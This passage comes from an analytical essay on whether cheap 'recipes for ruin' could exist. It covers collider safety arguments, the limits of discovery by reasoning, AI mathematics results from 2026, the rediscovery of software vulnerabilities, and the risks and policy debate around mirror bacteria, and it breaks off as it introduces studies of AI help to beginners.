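The lunar evidence has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and the debris keeps moving fast, whereas two beams colliding head-on can leave debris nearly at rest. A strangelet might break up as it passed through the Moon but survive if it formed slowly inside a collider. Another estimate avoided this problem by considering collisions in open space, where any strangelets produced would eventually fall into stars and make them explode. It put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. However, Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that this limit fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last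 long enough to do harm on Earth. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined several such loopholes and noted that they do not affect the theoretical case for safety.

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on that theoretical case. A disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough, their stable form had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Experts thought each of these conditions unlikely. Theory strongly favours a positive charge, which would make the lumps harmless because they would repel nuclei.

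CERN, the European physics laboratory, commissioned similar reviews for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, confirmed a 2003 finding that the machine was safe, partly because some cosmic rays collide at higher energies. When the most energetic ones measured, at about 10²⁰ electronvolts, hit a proton at rest, the collision energy is about thirty times the LHC's design energy. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and *The Black Hole Case* questions their independence. Their ties to CERN are a reason to want outside checks, although anyone can check the cosmic-ray data.

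### Correcting for survival

Cosmic-ray evidence has the same weakness as the historical record, since nobody would be alive to observe a collision that destroyed the Earth. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tries to correct for this. For most disasters, it can use places whose destruction people would have survived. Mercury and Neptune, for example, haven't turned into black holes or strange matter. That doesn't work for a vacuum collapse, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from it.

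Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age. Suppose that catastrophes sterilise any region of space once every τ years on average, so that its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because most regions would be sterilised before later planets could produce observers. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause such a catastrophe, and so put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

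Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, calls this a fundamental error. If a catastrophe can destroy only planets that already exist, a planet that forms late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early, so its formation date is no evidence about the risk. He is right about asteroids and strangelets. Vacuum collapse, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, is different because it would ruin a region of space whether or not a planet had formed there.

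Kent's other objection weakens their figure for accelerators more. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, natural collisions might be only ten times as dangerous as the machine, rather than 1,000 times. The limit would then rise to 10⁻¹⁰ per year, or an expected loss of up to 0.8 lives a year in a population of 8 billion.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues noticed that figures like these leave out the chance that the argument behind them is mistaken. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, and the two cases can't overlap, so the total risk is the sum of the risk in each:

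P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues take a report that puts this at one in a billion. They suppose that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if there is one, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

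The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A lower calculated probability would therefore hardly reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Replacing the report's one in a billion with that figure lowers the total only from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million.

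One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and journals never retract many flawed papers. The strangelet estimate based on exploding stars took about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety case for survivorship bias.

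The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that CERN's review shouldn't settle the question.

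This seems too severe. A flaw in a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, since most flawed arguments for ordinary conclusions still have true conclusions. A strangelet disaster would also require several independent surprises in physics. Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their reasoning might rule out even dropping a pencil. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Accelerators are an intermediate case, because people have described mechanisms for disaster but there are good reasons to doubt each of them.

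The best remedy is to have several independent arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any tiny black holes made at the LHC should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they could lose it, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real figure is probably higher, because the arguments share some theory and come from the same two people.

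### What chance has not tried

Natural trials are good evidence about the risk from accelerators, because the machines copy something that already happens in nature, but they are much less informative about things people deliberately design. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits don't generally apply to disasters that need human technology, such as those caused by engineered microorganisms or nanotechnology.

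Nielsen makes this point with ice-nine. He has heard people argue that if it were possible, a seed crystal would have formed by chance and the oceans would already be solid. He finds this only somewhat reassuring. It implies that an accident is unlikely in the next thousand years, but only fairly simple seeds could have formed by chance so far. A seed of 76 molecules, with ten possible placements for each, would have more arrangements than the oceans could have produced in four billion years, even if every water molecule had produced a new one a trillion times a second.

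For water, that calculation overstates Nielsen's case, because crystals don't form by trying every arrangement at random. Molecules tend to settle into positions of lower energy, which is how ordinary ice forms. A simple crystal more stable than liquid water would have had a good chance of appearing somewhere in four billion years. Chance has been a much poorer test of structures that this tendency doesn't favour, and it hasn't tested substances that never existed before people made them.

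Something like ice-nine has happened on a small scale with one of those substances, the HIV drug ritonavir. In 1998 a new, more stable crystal form of the drug appeared in its manufacturer's factories. The new form dissolved poorly, and once seeds of it had spread, the company could no longer reliably make the old form and had to withdraw the capsules. Earth's four billion years of chemistry held no evidence of this risk because the molecule was only a few years old. The change affected only the supply of ritonavir, whereas a recipe for ruin would have to work on something as widespread as seawater, air or living cells.

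Physics therefore rules out blowing up the planet with a small store of energy, or setting the air or the sea alight with a bomb. Collisions of the kinds that cosmic rays have long produced are extremely unlikely to cause a disaster, though scientific arguments are wrong too often for figures like 10⁻⁴⁰ to be meaningful. Physics can't rule out a designed process that spreads through common materials or living things, because living things already spread this way without breaking any physical law.

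No one can rule out such processes as a group, either. Physicists could test Teller's fear because he had named the reaction, so they knew which rates to compare and which measurements to make. They can't do this for a reaction that nobody has thought of.

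## Whether a plan could be found by thinking

A dangerous process will probably do no harm until somebody thinks of it, so the world's safety depends partly on what can be discovered by thinking alone. Nielsen describes three barriers to discovery that apply to both people and machines. The intellectual barrier is the difficulty of having the right idea, the resource barrier is the cost of equipment and labour, and the experimental barrier is the need to observe facts that nobody could deduce.

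### The three barriers

Many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 may have to try 24 prime numbers to find a factor, and for a similar product of about 600 digits, no known method would let today's computers finish in a lifetime. Nielsen thinks many problems of technical design and mathematical proof are roughly like this, and he expects even a superintelligence to fail to solve some of them.

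His example of the resource barrier is the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists predicted decades before anyone detected it. The physicists who looked for it were clever enough to save some money by designing better detectors, but they still had to build an enormous accelerator. This barrier protects the world less than it might seem to, because a recipe for ruin has to be cheap only for the person who carries it out. A government or a company could spend billions on the research, perhaps while looking for something else, and the teenager would then need only the instructions.

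Nielsen illustrates the experimental barrier with medicine. He imagines a researcher with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, who might be able to deduce that a molecule like DNA is possible, but not that human beings are made with it. That fact depends on how life began and evolved, so people had to discover it by observation. Doctors keep discovering whole systems in the body that nobody knew about. Climate science, psychology and astrophysics also depend heavily on accidents of history that nobody could deduce by thought alone.

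### Where an accurate theory exists

According to Nielsen, thinking alone achieves the most where people already have an extremely accurate theory that includes the relevant facts. For example, in the 1970s researchers discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. They didn't need a laboratory, because everything they used came from existing ideas about computation. Nielsen calls this the discovery of a new phenomenon rather than engineering, and he expects a superintelligence to find many more such phenomena in existing theories.

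But the consequences of an accurate theory can be hard to work out. Quantum mechanics describes ordinary matter extremely well, yet a full description of n particles that can each be in two states takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵, and for 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, with mixed results. In 2023 Nielsen wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody could yet derive the equations for flowing water from the basic equation of quantum mechanics. The more stable form of the drug ritonavir also followed from known physics, but its manufacturer learned of it only when it appeared in the factories.

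A dispute in one of Nielsen's footnotes shows what thought might have achieved in the past. He had suggested on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have thought its way to nuclear weapons, because it would have needed many experiments before the possibility even seemed plausible. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was enough to make very large explosions worth taking seriously, since nobody could explain what powered it. Modern figures show how big the puzzle was. The Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If it were made of coal, which releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, it would burn out after

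2 × 10³⁰ × 3 × 10⁷ / 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 5,000 years. So a good enough thinker could have inferred that matter holds some far larger store of energy. The Sun gives no hint, though, that one rare form of uranium would release such energy in a bomb. Nielsen and Branwen can both be right, because it is much easier to suspect that a power exists than to work out how to use it.

The same difference matters for recipes for ruin. Reasoning can sometimes identify a danger well before anyone could create it, as biologists did with mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. But a recipe has to contain every working detail, and some of those details may be facts nobody has measured.

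### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics tests the intellectual barrier most directly, because it requires no equipment and its facts don't depend on accidents of history. Until recently, AI could do little original work in it. In May 2026, a model made by the company OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases.

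Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of all the problems the model attempted. The model solved special cases of another 27 per cent of the 372. Most of the results were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying one case after another.

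The most striking of these results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, and the hypothesis says they are all on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip, but OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip.

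Six weeks later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran it through several independent checkers. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that both the proof and the statement it proves are correct.

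According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. In an earlier attempt, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but unintentionally produced another new result about the same function. Someone who searches hard for one thing may find something else, which matters if some of the possible discoveries are dangerous.

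Few people expected the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each, before the end of the year. Experts have therefore been poor judges of what is out of reach even in their own field, as Rutherford was in 1933. The belief that a recipe would be too hard to think of is now a much weaker reason to feel safe than it was a year ago.

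Some of these discoveries also came from combining existing knowledge. According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Nielsen worries that dangerous research can work the same way, with several discoveries that are each only moderately concerning combining into something much worse. He calls this "scientific dysergy" and gives nuclear weapons as one example. If the pieces were already in print, someone could notice such a combination without running a new experiment.

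None of this proves that AI can reason as well about the physical world. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even the proof about flowing liquids didn't have to show that real water obeys the equations it used.

### The price of a test

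Mathematics is also unusual because checking an answer is so cheap. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and keep whichever one passes, as Hindustan Times points out. If each idea has a chance p of working, a searcher will need 1/p ideas on average, so the expected cost is

(cost of an idea + cost of a test) / p

Suppose, with invented figures, that one idea in 10,000 works and that each idea costs a cent to produce. If software can test an idea for another cent, finding one that works costs about $200. If each test is a laboratory experiment that costs $1,000, it costs about $10 million. A searcher with better understanding can propose ideas that are more likely to work, and if one in 100 works, the laboratory bill falls to $100,000. So when ideas have to be tested by experiment, intelligence helps by choosing better experiments, and producing more guesses achieves little.

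Thinking with AI has become cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly put this at $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts had cost that much, each result would have cost nearly eleven times as much, about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still less than a month's pay for many mathematicians. The hardest problems cost far more. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that only organisations that can spend on the same scale will be able to reproduce such results. A few large companies are therefore much better placed at present than a lone attacker to make the hardest discoveries, although prices have been falling quickly.

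Laboratory experiments still take equipment and time, even if ideas become easy to generate. If AI supplies ideas faster than anyone can test them, the untested ones will pile up, but that wouldn't mean science had stalled. A laboratory that used to get ten ideas a month and test them all might now get twenty and test twelve. Its backlog would grow by eight a month even though it was running more experiments than before.

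Experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up a project. If a project takes four years of thinking and six years of experiments, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten years to about six. If the machine also chose experiments so well that half of them became unnecessary, the total would fall to about three years. That would be a huge change for institutions that have to respond, but discovery would still take years.

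Someone looking for a recipe for ruin would also struggle to test one, because a successful full trial would destroy the world. They could test only parts of the plan, or a small version in a sealed container. An AI that only reasoned might therefore produce a long list of plausible plans, most of which would fail. If one plan in a list of 1,000 worked, a teenager who needed a month to try each would take up to 83 years to find it. The list would be more dangerous if many people worked through it at once, or if the AI could simulate the plans accurately enough to rule out those that would fail.

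### Old code with undiscovered flaws

Software is the best-measured example of hidden dangers in something that people thought they knew. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owners forbid. Bash, a program on a large share of the world's servers, contained a serious one from 1989 until 2014. Anybody could read the code during those 25 years, and a great many programmers used Bash every day, before one person looked in the right place and found the flaw.

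One can argue from cases like this that if capable people overlooked serious flaws for decades in code they had written themselves, they have surely overlooked more in chemistry and biology, which nobody wrote or fully understands. Years without a disaster may mean only that the searchers weren't good enough.

An attack requires more than a flaw, however. Some flaws are hard to use or give access to nothing valuable, and criminals may already have methods that work. Suppose attackers used only one known flaw in 100. Companies could tolerate that because most attacks do limited harm, but if 100 recipes for ruin existed, the use of even one could destroy the world. A recipe also corresponds to a working attack rather than to a flaw, since it has to include exact instructions.

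Someone also has to repair each flaw after it is found. Volunteers maintain many widely used programs, and if machines report flaws faster than volunteers can read the reports, a growing number of known flaws will go unrepaired. Even after a flaw is repaired, users aren't protected until they install the repair.

### Few or endless

Whether searching for flaws helps defenders depends on how many flaws there are, a question the security expert Dan Geer raised in a 2014 talk, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. Each repair noticeably reduces what is left for attackers if flaws are sparse, but makes hardly any difference if they are dense.

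Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and an attacker is going to find one of them at random. If defenders fix 15, there is a 75 per cent chance that they have fixed the one the attacker would have found. If the program has 10,000 flaws, fixing 15 gives only a 0.15 per cent chance.

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, but researchers can measure how often two people find the same one. If one team finds 100 flaws, another independently finds 100, and 20 appear on both lists, then the second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. It has probably found about a fifth of all flaws too, so the total is roughly

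100 × 100 / 20 = 500

If the teams found just one flaw in common, the estimate would be 10,000. The method tends to underestimate the total, because both teams will find the easy flaws and miss the hardest.

Two studies from 2017 gave rather different estimates of how often other people rediscover a software vulnerability. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent are rediscovered within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 secret exploits and found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent after a year. The gap is not very surprising, because Herr and colleagues looked largely at popular software that many people were searching at once, while the RAND figure leaves out any rediscovery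 that the finder also kept secret.

On either figure, defenders would not quickly run out of flaws to fix, but repairs would still be worthwhile. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found something similar in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws in the system's original code declined slowly, while programmers kept adding new code with new flaws.

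These studies predate capable AI. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so rediscovery should become more common. That would favour defenders who search first and repair quickly, but it would also make secrets harder to keep. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, a secret flaw has about a 56 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years (0.943¹⁰). At 20 per cent a year, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

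The same question applies to recipes for ruin, and the answer would affect whether anyone should look for them. If only two or three exist, a trustworthy group that found them early could prepare a defence against each. If thousands exist, defending against three would leave the world about as exposed as before, and the search would have created three dangerous secrets. There is no rediscovery rate for recipes, because no recipe has been discovered.

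### Ruling out a whole class

Programmers can also prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, rather than find such flaws one at a time. Microsoft developed Lean to check software this way before mathematicians took it up, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The work can be extremely slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. An AI that can help produce 17 million lines of Lean for one theorem may speed up the work.

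Such a proof rules out every flaw of that kind, however many the program might have had. But it covers only the properties that people specified, so it can miss a mistake they never thought of. Mathematicians have the same problem. Lean can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person has to check that the statement is the right one.

Physics has a few results of this type, such as Weaver and Wood's calculation that no bomb could start a self-sustaining nuclear explosion in the air or the sea. If AI makes such calculations as easy as it has made mathematical proofs, physicists could examine many more processes and rule out a good number of them. But they could only examine processes that a person or machine had described. Nobody can reason about the biosphere from a complete description, the way a programmer can reason about a program from its text.

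### How nature differs from software

The analogy with software is weakest on how common serious flaws are likely to be. People write software in a hurry and test it for a few months or years. Accidents have tested nature for billions of years, which makes simple weaknesses less likely, but that testing gives little protection against anything deliberately designed.

A short command may also make a program erase everything it controls, and it works as well on the millionth machine as on the first, whereas most matter resists change in some way. Copies of a program are identical, so one flaw can affect all of them, while forests and animals vary. These differences make a hidden recipe less likely to exist than a search of old code would suggest. This argument is weaker for substances that are the same everywhere, such as water.

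Ideas are easier to test in software than in nature. A hacker can attack a private copy of a program millions of times without anyone noticing, while a chemist has to buy materials, wait for results and risk injury. This makes a recipe harder to find, but no less likely to exist. It also means that people have examined nature far less thoroughly than popular software, so the lack of a known recipe is weaker evidence that none exists.

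Once someone finds a serious weakness, it is much worse for it to be in nature than in software. Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the maintainer privately, and the maintainer can send a fix to every user. No one can change the laws of chemistry, so if a common material has a dangerous property, people can only guard the material, hide the knowledge or protect whatever is at risk, and each of these may take years. People also can't restore a dead population the way companies restore their computers from backups after an attack.

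Also, no software flaw on record has come close to ending civilisation. These flaws are strong evidence that old, familiar systems hold more surprises than their users suspect, but almost no evidence that any of those surprises would kill everyone. Someone who believes in recipes for ruin needs a further reason to think that nature's worst flaws are so much worse than software's.

Living things differ least from software. A cell follows instructions written in DNA, copies itself and passes on its mistakes, and biologists can now read and edit those instructions much as programmers edit code. However, repairs can still be made only as fast as medicine allows.

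## Biology as the nearest candidate

Living things already do much of what a recipe for ruin would have to do. They copy themselves from materials around them and travel beyond where they were released. Because an epidemic sustains its own spread, a small group could in principle start one as large as a big state programme could.

People who fear recipes for ruin tend to begin with biology. An engineered virus was the main example in Nielsen's 2025 talk, and Bostrom's semi-skilled team became a clear threat to civilisation only when he gave it a biological agent. The sceptics' figures on guns and bombs are little help here, and self-replicating agents have no close equivalent of fissile material. Sceptics can reply that biological work takes skills nobody learns from reading, and that even a terrible disease would leave survivors.

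### Reversed life

The most alarming candidate that scientists have publicly described is a mirror bacterium, an organism that doesn't exist. Many of life's molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. On its own it would work as well as an ordinary bacterium, but enzymes and immune receptors recognise molecules by their shape, so those of other organisms might not recognise its molecules. A researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, compared the receptors to right-handed gloves, which don't fit a left hand.

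A mirror bacterium is the clearest real example of something that has never arisen by chance. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse the handedness of all the cell's molecules at once. So the absence of a mirror plague over four billion years is no evidence about what a mirror bacterium would do.

Biologists had discussed mirror organisms for decades, and some hoped to build one, mainly out of curiosity. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) called on everyone to stop pursuing that goal. The article appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Several had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted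 that the danger was serious.

They changed their minds largely because mirror bacteria might evade the immune system. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares fragments for immune cells to detect, and they didn't reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If the immune system barely responded to a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might keep multiplying until it killed its host. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* compares this to immune deficiencies, in which normally harmless microbes can be deadly. A mirror bacterium also might not need special adaptations to its host, so a single kind could infect a wide range of animals and plants.

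A mirror bacterium might also have few natural enemies outdoors. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might leave it alone. Mirror versions of antibiotics could perhaps treat some patients, but nobody could use them across whole forests and oceans. Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including people. They gave no probability and called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would be safe.

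The first mirror bacterium would most likely have come from well-meaning researchers. Its escape would have been a Type-0 disaster in Bostrom's scheme, an accident caused by a hidden risk. Researchers found the risk by reasoning, at least a decade before anyone could encounter it. Their warning is the closest anyone has come to giving sceptics the example they demand, and it was fairly safe to publish because nobody can yet act on it.

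### How far off it is

Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that scientists lack both the ingredients and the recipe needed to make mirror life. The ingredients are mirror forms of everything a cell needs to function, and the recipe is a method for turning non-living parts into a living cell, which nobody has managed even with ordinary molecules.

Making mirror molecules is slow. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China, reports in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025) that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which biologists haven't yet described. The group has also been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles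 proteins in a cell, and Zhu expects this to take several more years.

Work on ordinary synthetic cells has moved faster. On 1 July 2026 Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, announced SpudCells, the first synthetic cells to complete a full cycle of growth and division. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* explains that they can't make their own ribosomes and depend on researchers for ready-made protein machinery. After five generations only about 30 per cent had inherited the complete set of genes, and at that rate about 9 per cent would still have it after ten. Adamala also says the cells are not alive. She and her co-authors had always wanted research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue, although it would supply part of what a mirror cell requires.

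The usual estimate is still that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years. Glickstein (2026) repeated it in November in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. So mirror bacteria currently fail most of Nielsen's conditions. A government with $10 billion couldn't make one, let alone a teenager with $10,000. But the price might fall very suddenly. Each nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas one living mirror bacterium could multiply into any number of others, so a second group that got a sample wouldn't have to repeat the first group's work.

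### What people have decided since

Governments and scientific bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. According to the Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several charitable funders said they wouldn't fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for governments to agree on red lines well before such an organism becomes feasible.

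The most concrete decision so far came on 20 July 2026, when *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) put the creation of mirror organisms in a category of research that federal agencies may not fund. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed rules. The policy can't stop companies or rich individuals who take no federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping them would require a new law.

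The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended other risky research, concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms doesn't meet their criteria for an acceptable experiment. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, finds this curious because he regards the pair as fierce supporters of experiments that make existing germs more dangerous.

Zhu is the best-known critic of early restrictions. He accepts that a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but thinks it is premature to limit basic research because of something so remote. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. He proposes waiting to decide on further rules until someone builds the first self-replicating cell from ordinary biological parts, a checkpoint that SpudCells haven't reached.

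In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against adapting the rules as research proceeds, because they expect few reliable early signs and think the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Zhu's plan would work if many years passed between the first ordinary synthetic cell and the first mirror one. He has good reasons to expect such a gap, but they are based on the current speed of laboratory work, which his own research aims to increase. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most mirror molecules, only on mirror cells and a few components that would come just before them.

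Mirror bacteria are also easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that those weapons already existed when experts raised the alarm, and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria don't exist, and hardly anyone stands to gain much from them.

### Whether mirror bacteria would thrive

Some scientists doubt that mirror life is a threat. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one expert says they don't take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. That is a reason to think the danger is distant, but it doesn't affect how bad the harm would be.

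The chemist David Perrin raised a more substantial objection, that the warning gave too little attention to the immune system's capacity to respond, the complicated equipment that bacteria generally need to cause disease, and the huge number of existing drugs, according to the American Association of Immunologists, or AAI (2025). Zhu adds that some of the sugars on a bacterium's surface are less consistently handed than proteins. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than expected from experiments on single molecules.

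Food might be an even bigger obstacle. Most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for a mirror organism, which would have to compete with other organisms for those it could use. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled this competition in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) and concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely. Adamala and colleagues had also expected a nutritional disadvantage, but thought that freedom from predators might make up for it. Other researchers replied that the model may underestimate the risk, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*.

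The model is good evidence against the very worst outcome, but the calculation that Ord and colleagues applied to particle accelerators limits how far it can lower the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that it puts the chance of worldwide spread after a release at one in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a one in 20 chance that it leaves out something important, in which case the chance of spread is one in ten. The total is then

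0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.5 per cent, some fifty times the model's own figure. An organism that couldn't survive for long in the wild might also still kill many of the people it reached first.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement without making anything dangerous by studying how immune systems respond to isolated mirror molecules. Until they do, it seems fair to call mirror bacteria a possible catastrophe of unknown probability.

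### Skill that nobody can write down

Most fears about biology concern ordinary organisms, which scientists already know how to handle. The main reason to doubt that a small group could misuse them is that instructions leave out much of what an experienced biologist knows. This tacit knowledge includes how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy and how to guess why a procedure has stopped working. People usually learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

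Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, examined the history of state weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff and lasted for decades, but struggled to move work from one site to another. One plant received detailed instructions from sites that had already succeeded, but still needed several years and help from those sites' experienced staff to repeat the result. Secrecy made this worse by keeping apart people who needed to learn from one another. Iraq's programme had money and government support but made little progress beyond crude weapons.

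In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, reports a similar finding about published experiments that had alarmed the public because they seemed to turn a dangerous capability into a set of instructions. The scientists had relied on techniques that their laboratories had refined over many years. James Frank had made the same point about stolen bomb designs after the Nth Country Experiment.

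One of two good replies is that tacit skill doesn't stay tacit. Companies now sell kits that reduce a delicate procedure to a few steps, and specialist firms and robots do work that students once spent months learning. Vogel answers that kits fail too, and somebody has to know why. Hiring a firm also creates a witness, who may ask questions or screen the order.

The other reply is that state programmes had a harder task. Armies wanted weapons they could store, mass-produce and aim, and much of the Soviet difficulty was in production. Ted Taylor warned against judging a terrorist's bomb by military standards, and his warning applies with more force to a disease that spreads by itself. Still, a group would have to succeed at least once, and even well-funded amateurs, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, have failed to do that.

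### What AI adds to a beginner

An AI system that answers questions at any hour might provide some of the guidance that a mentor would have given. Researchers have tested this in two ways, with very different results.

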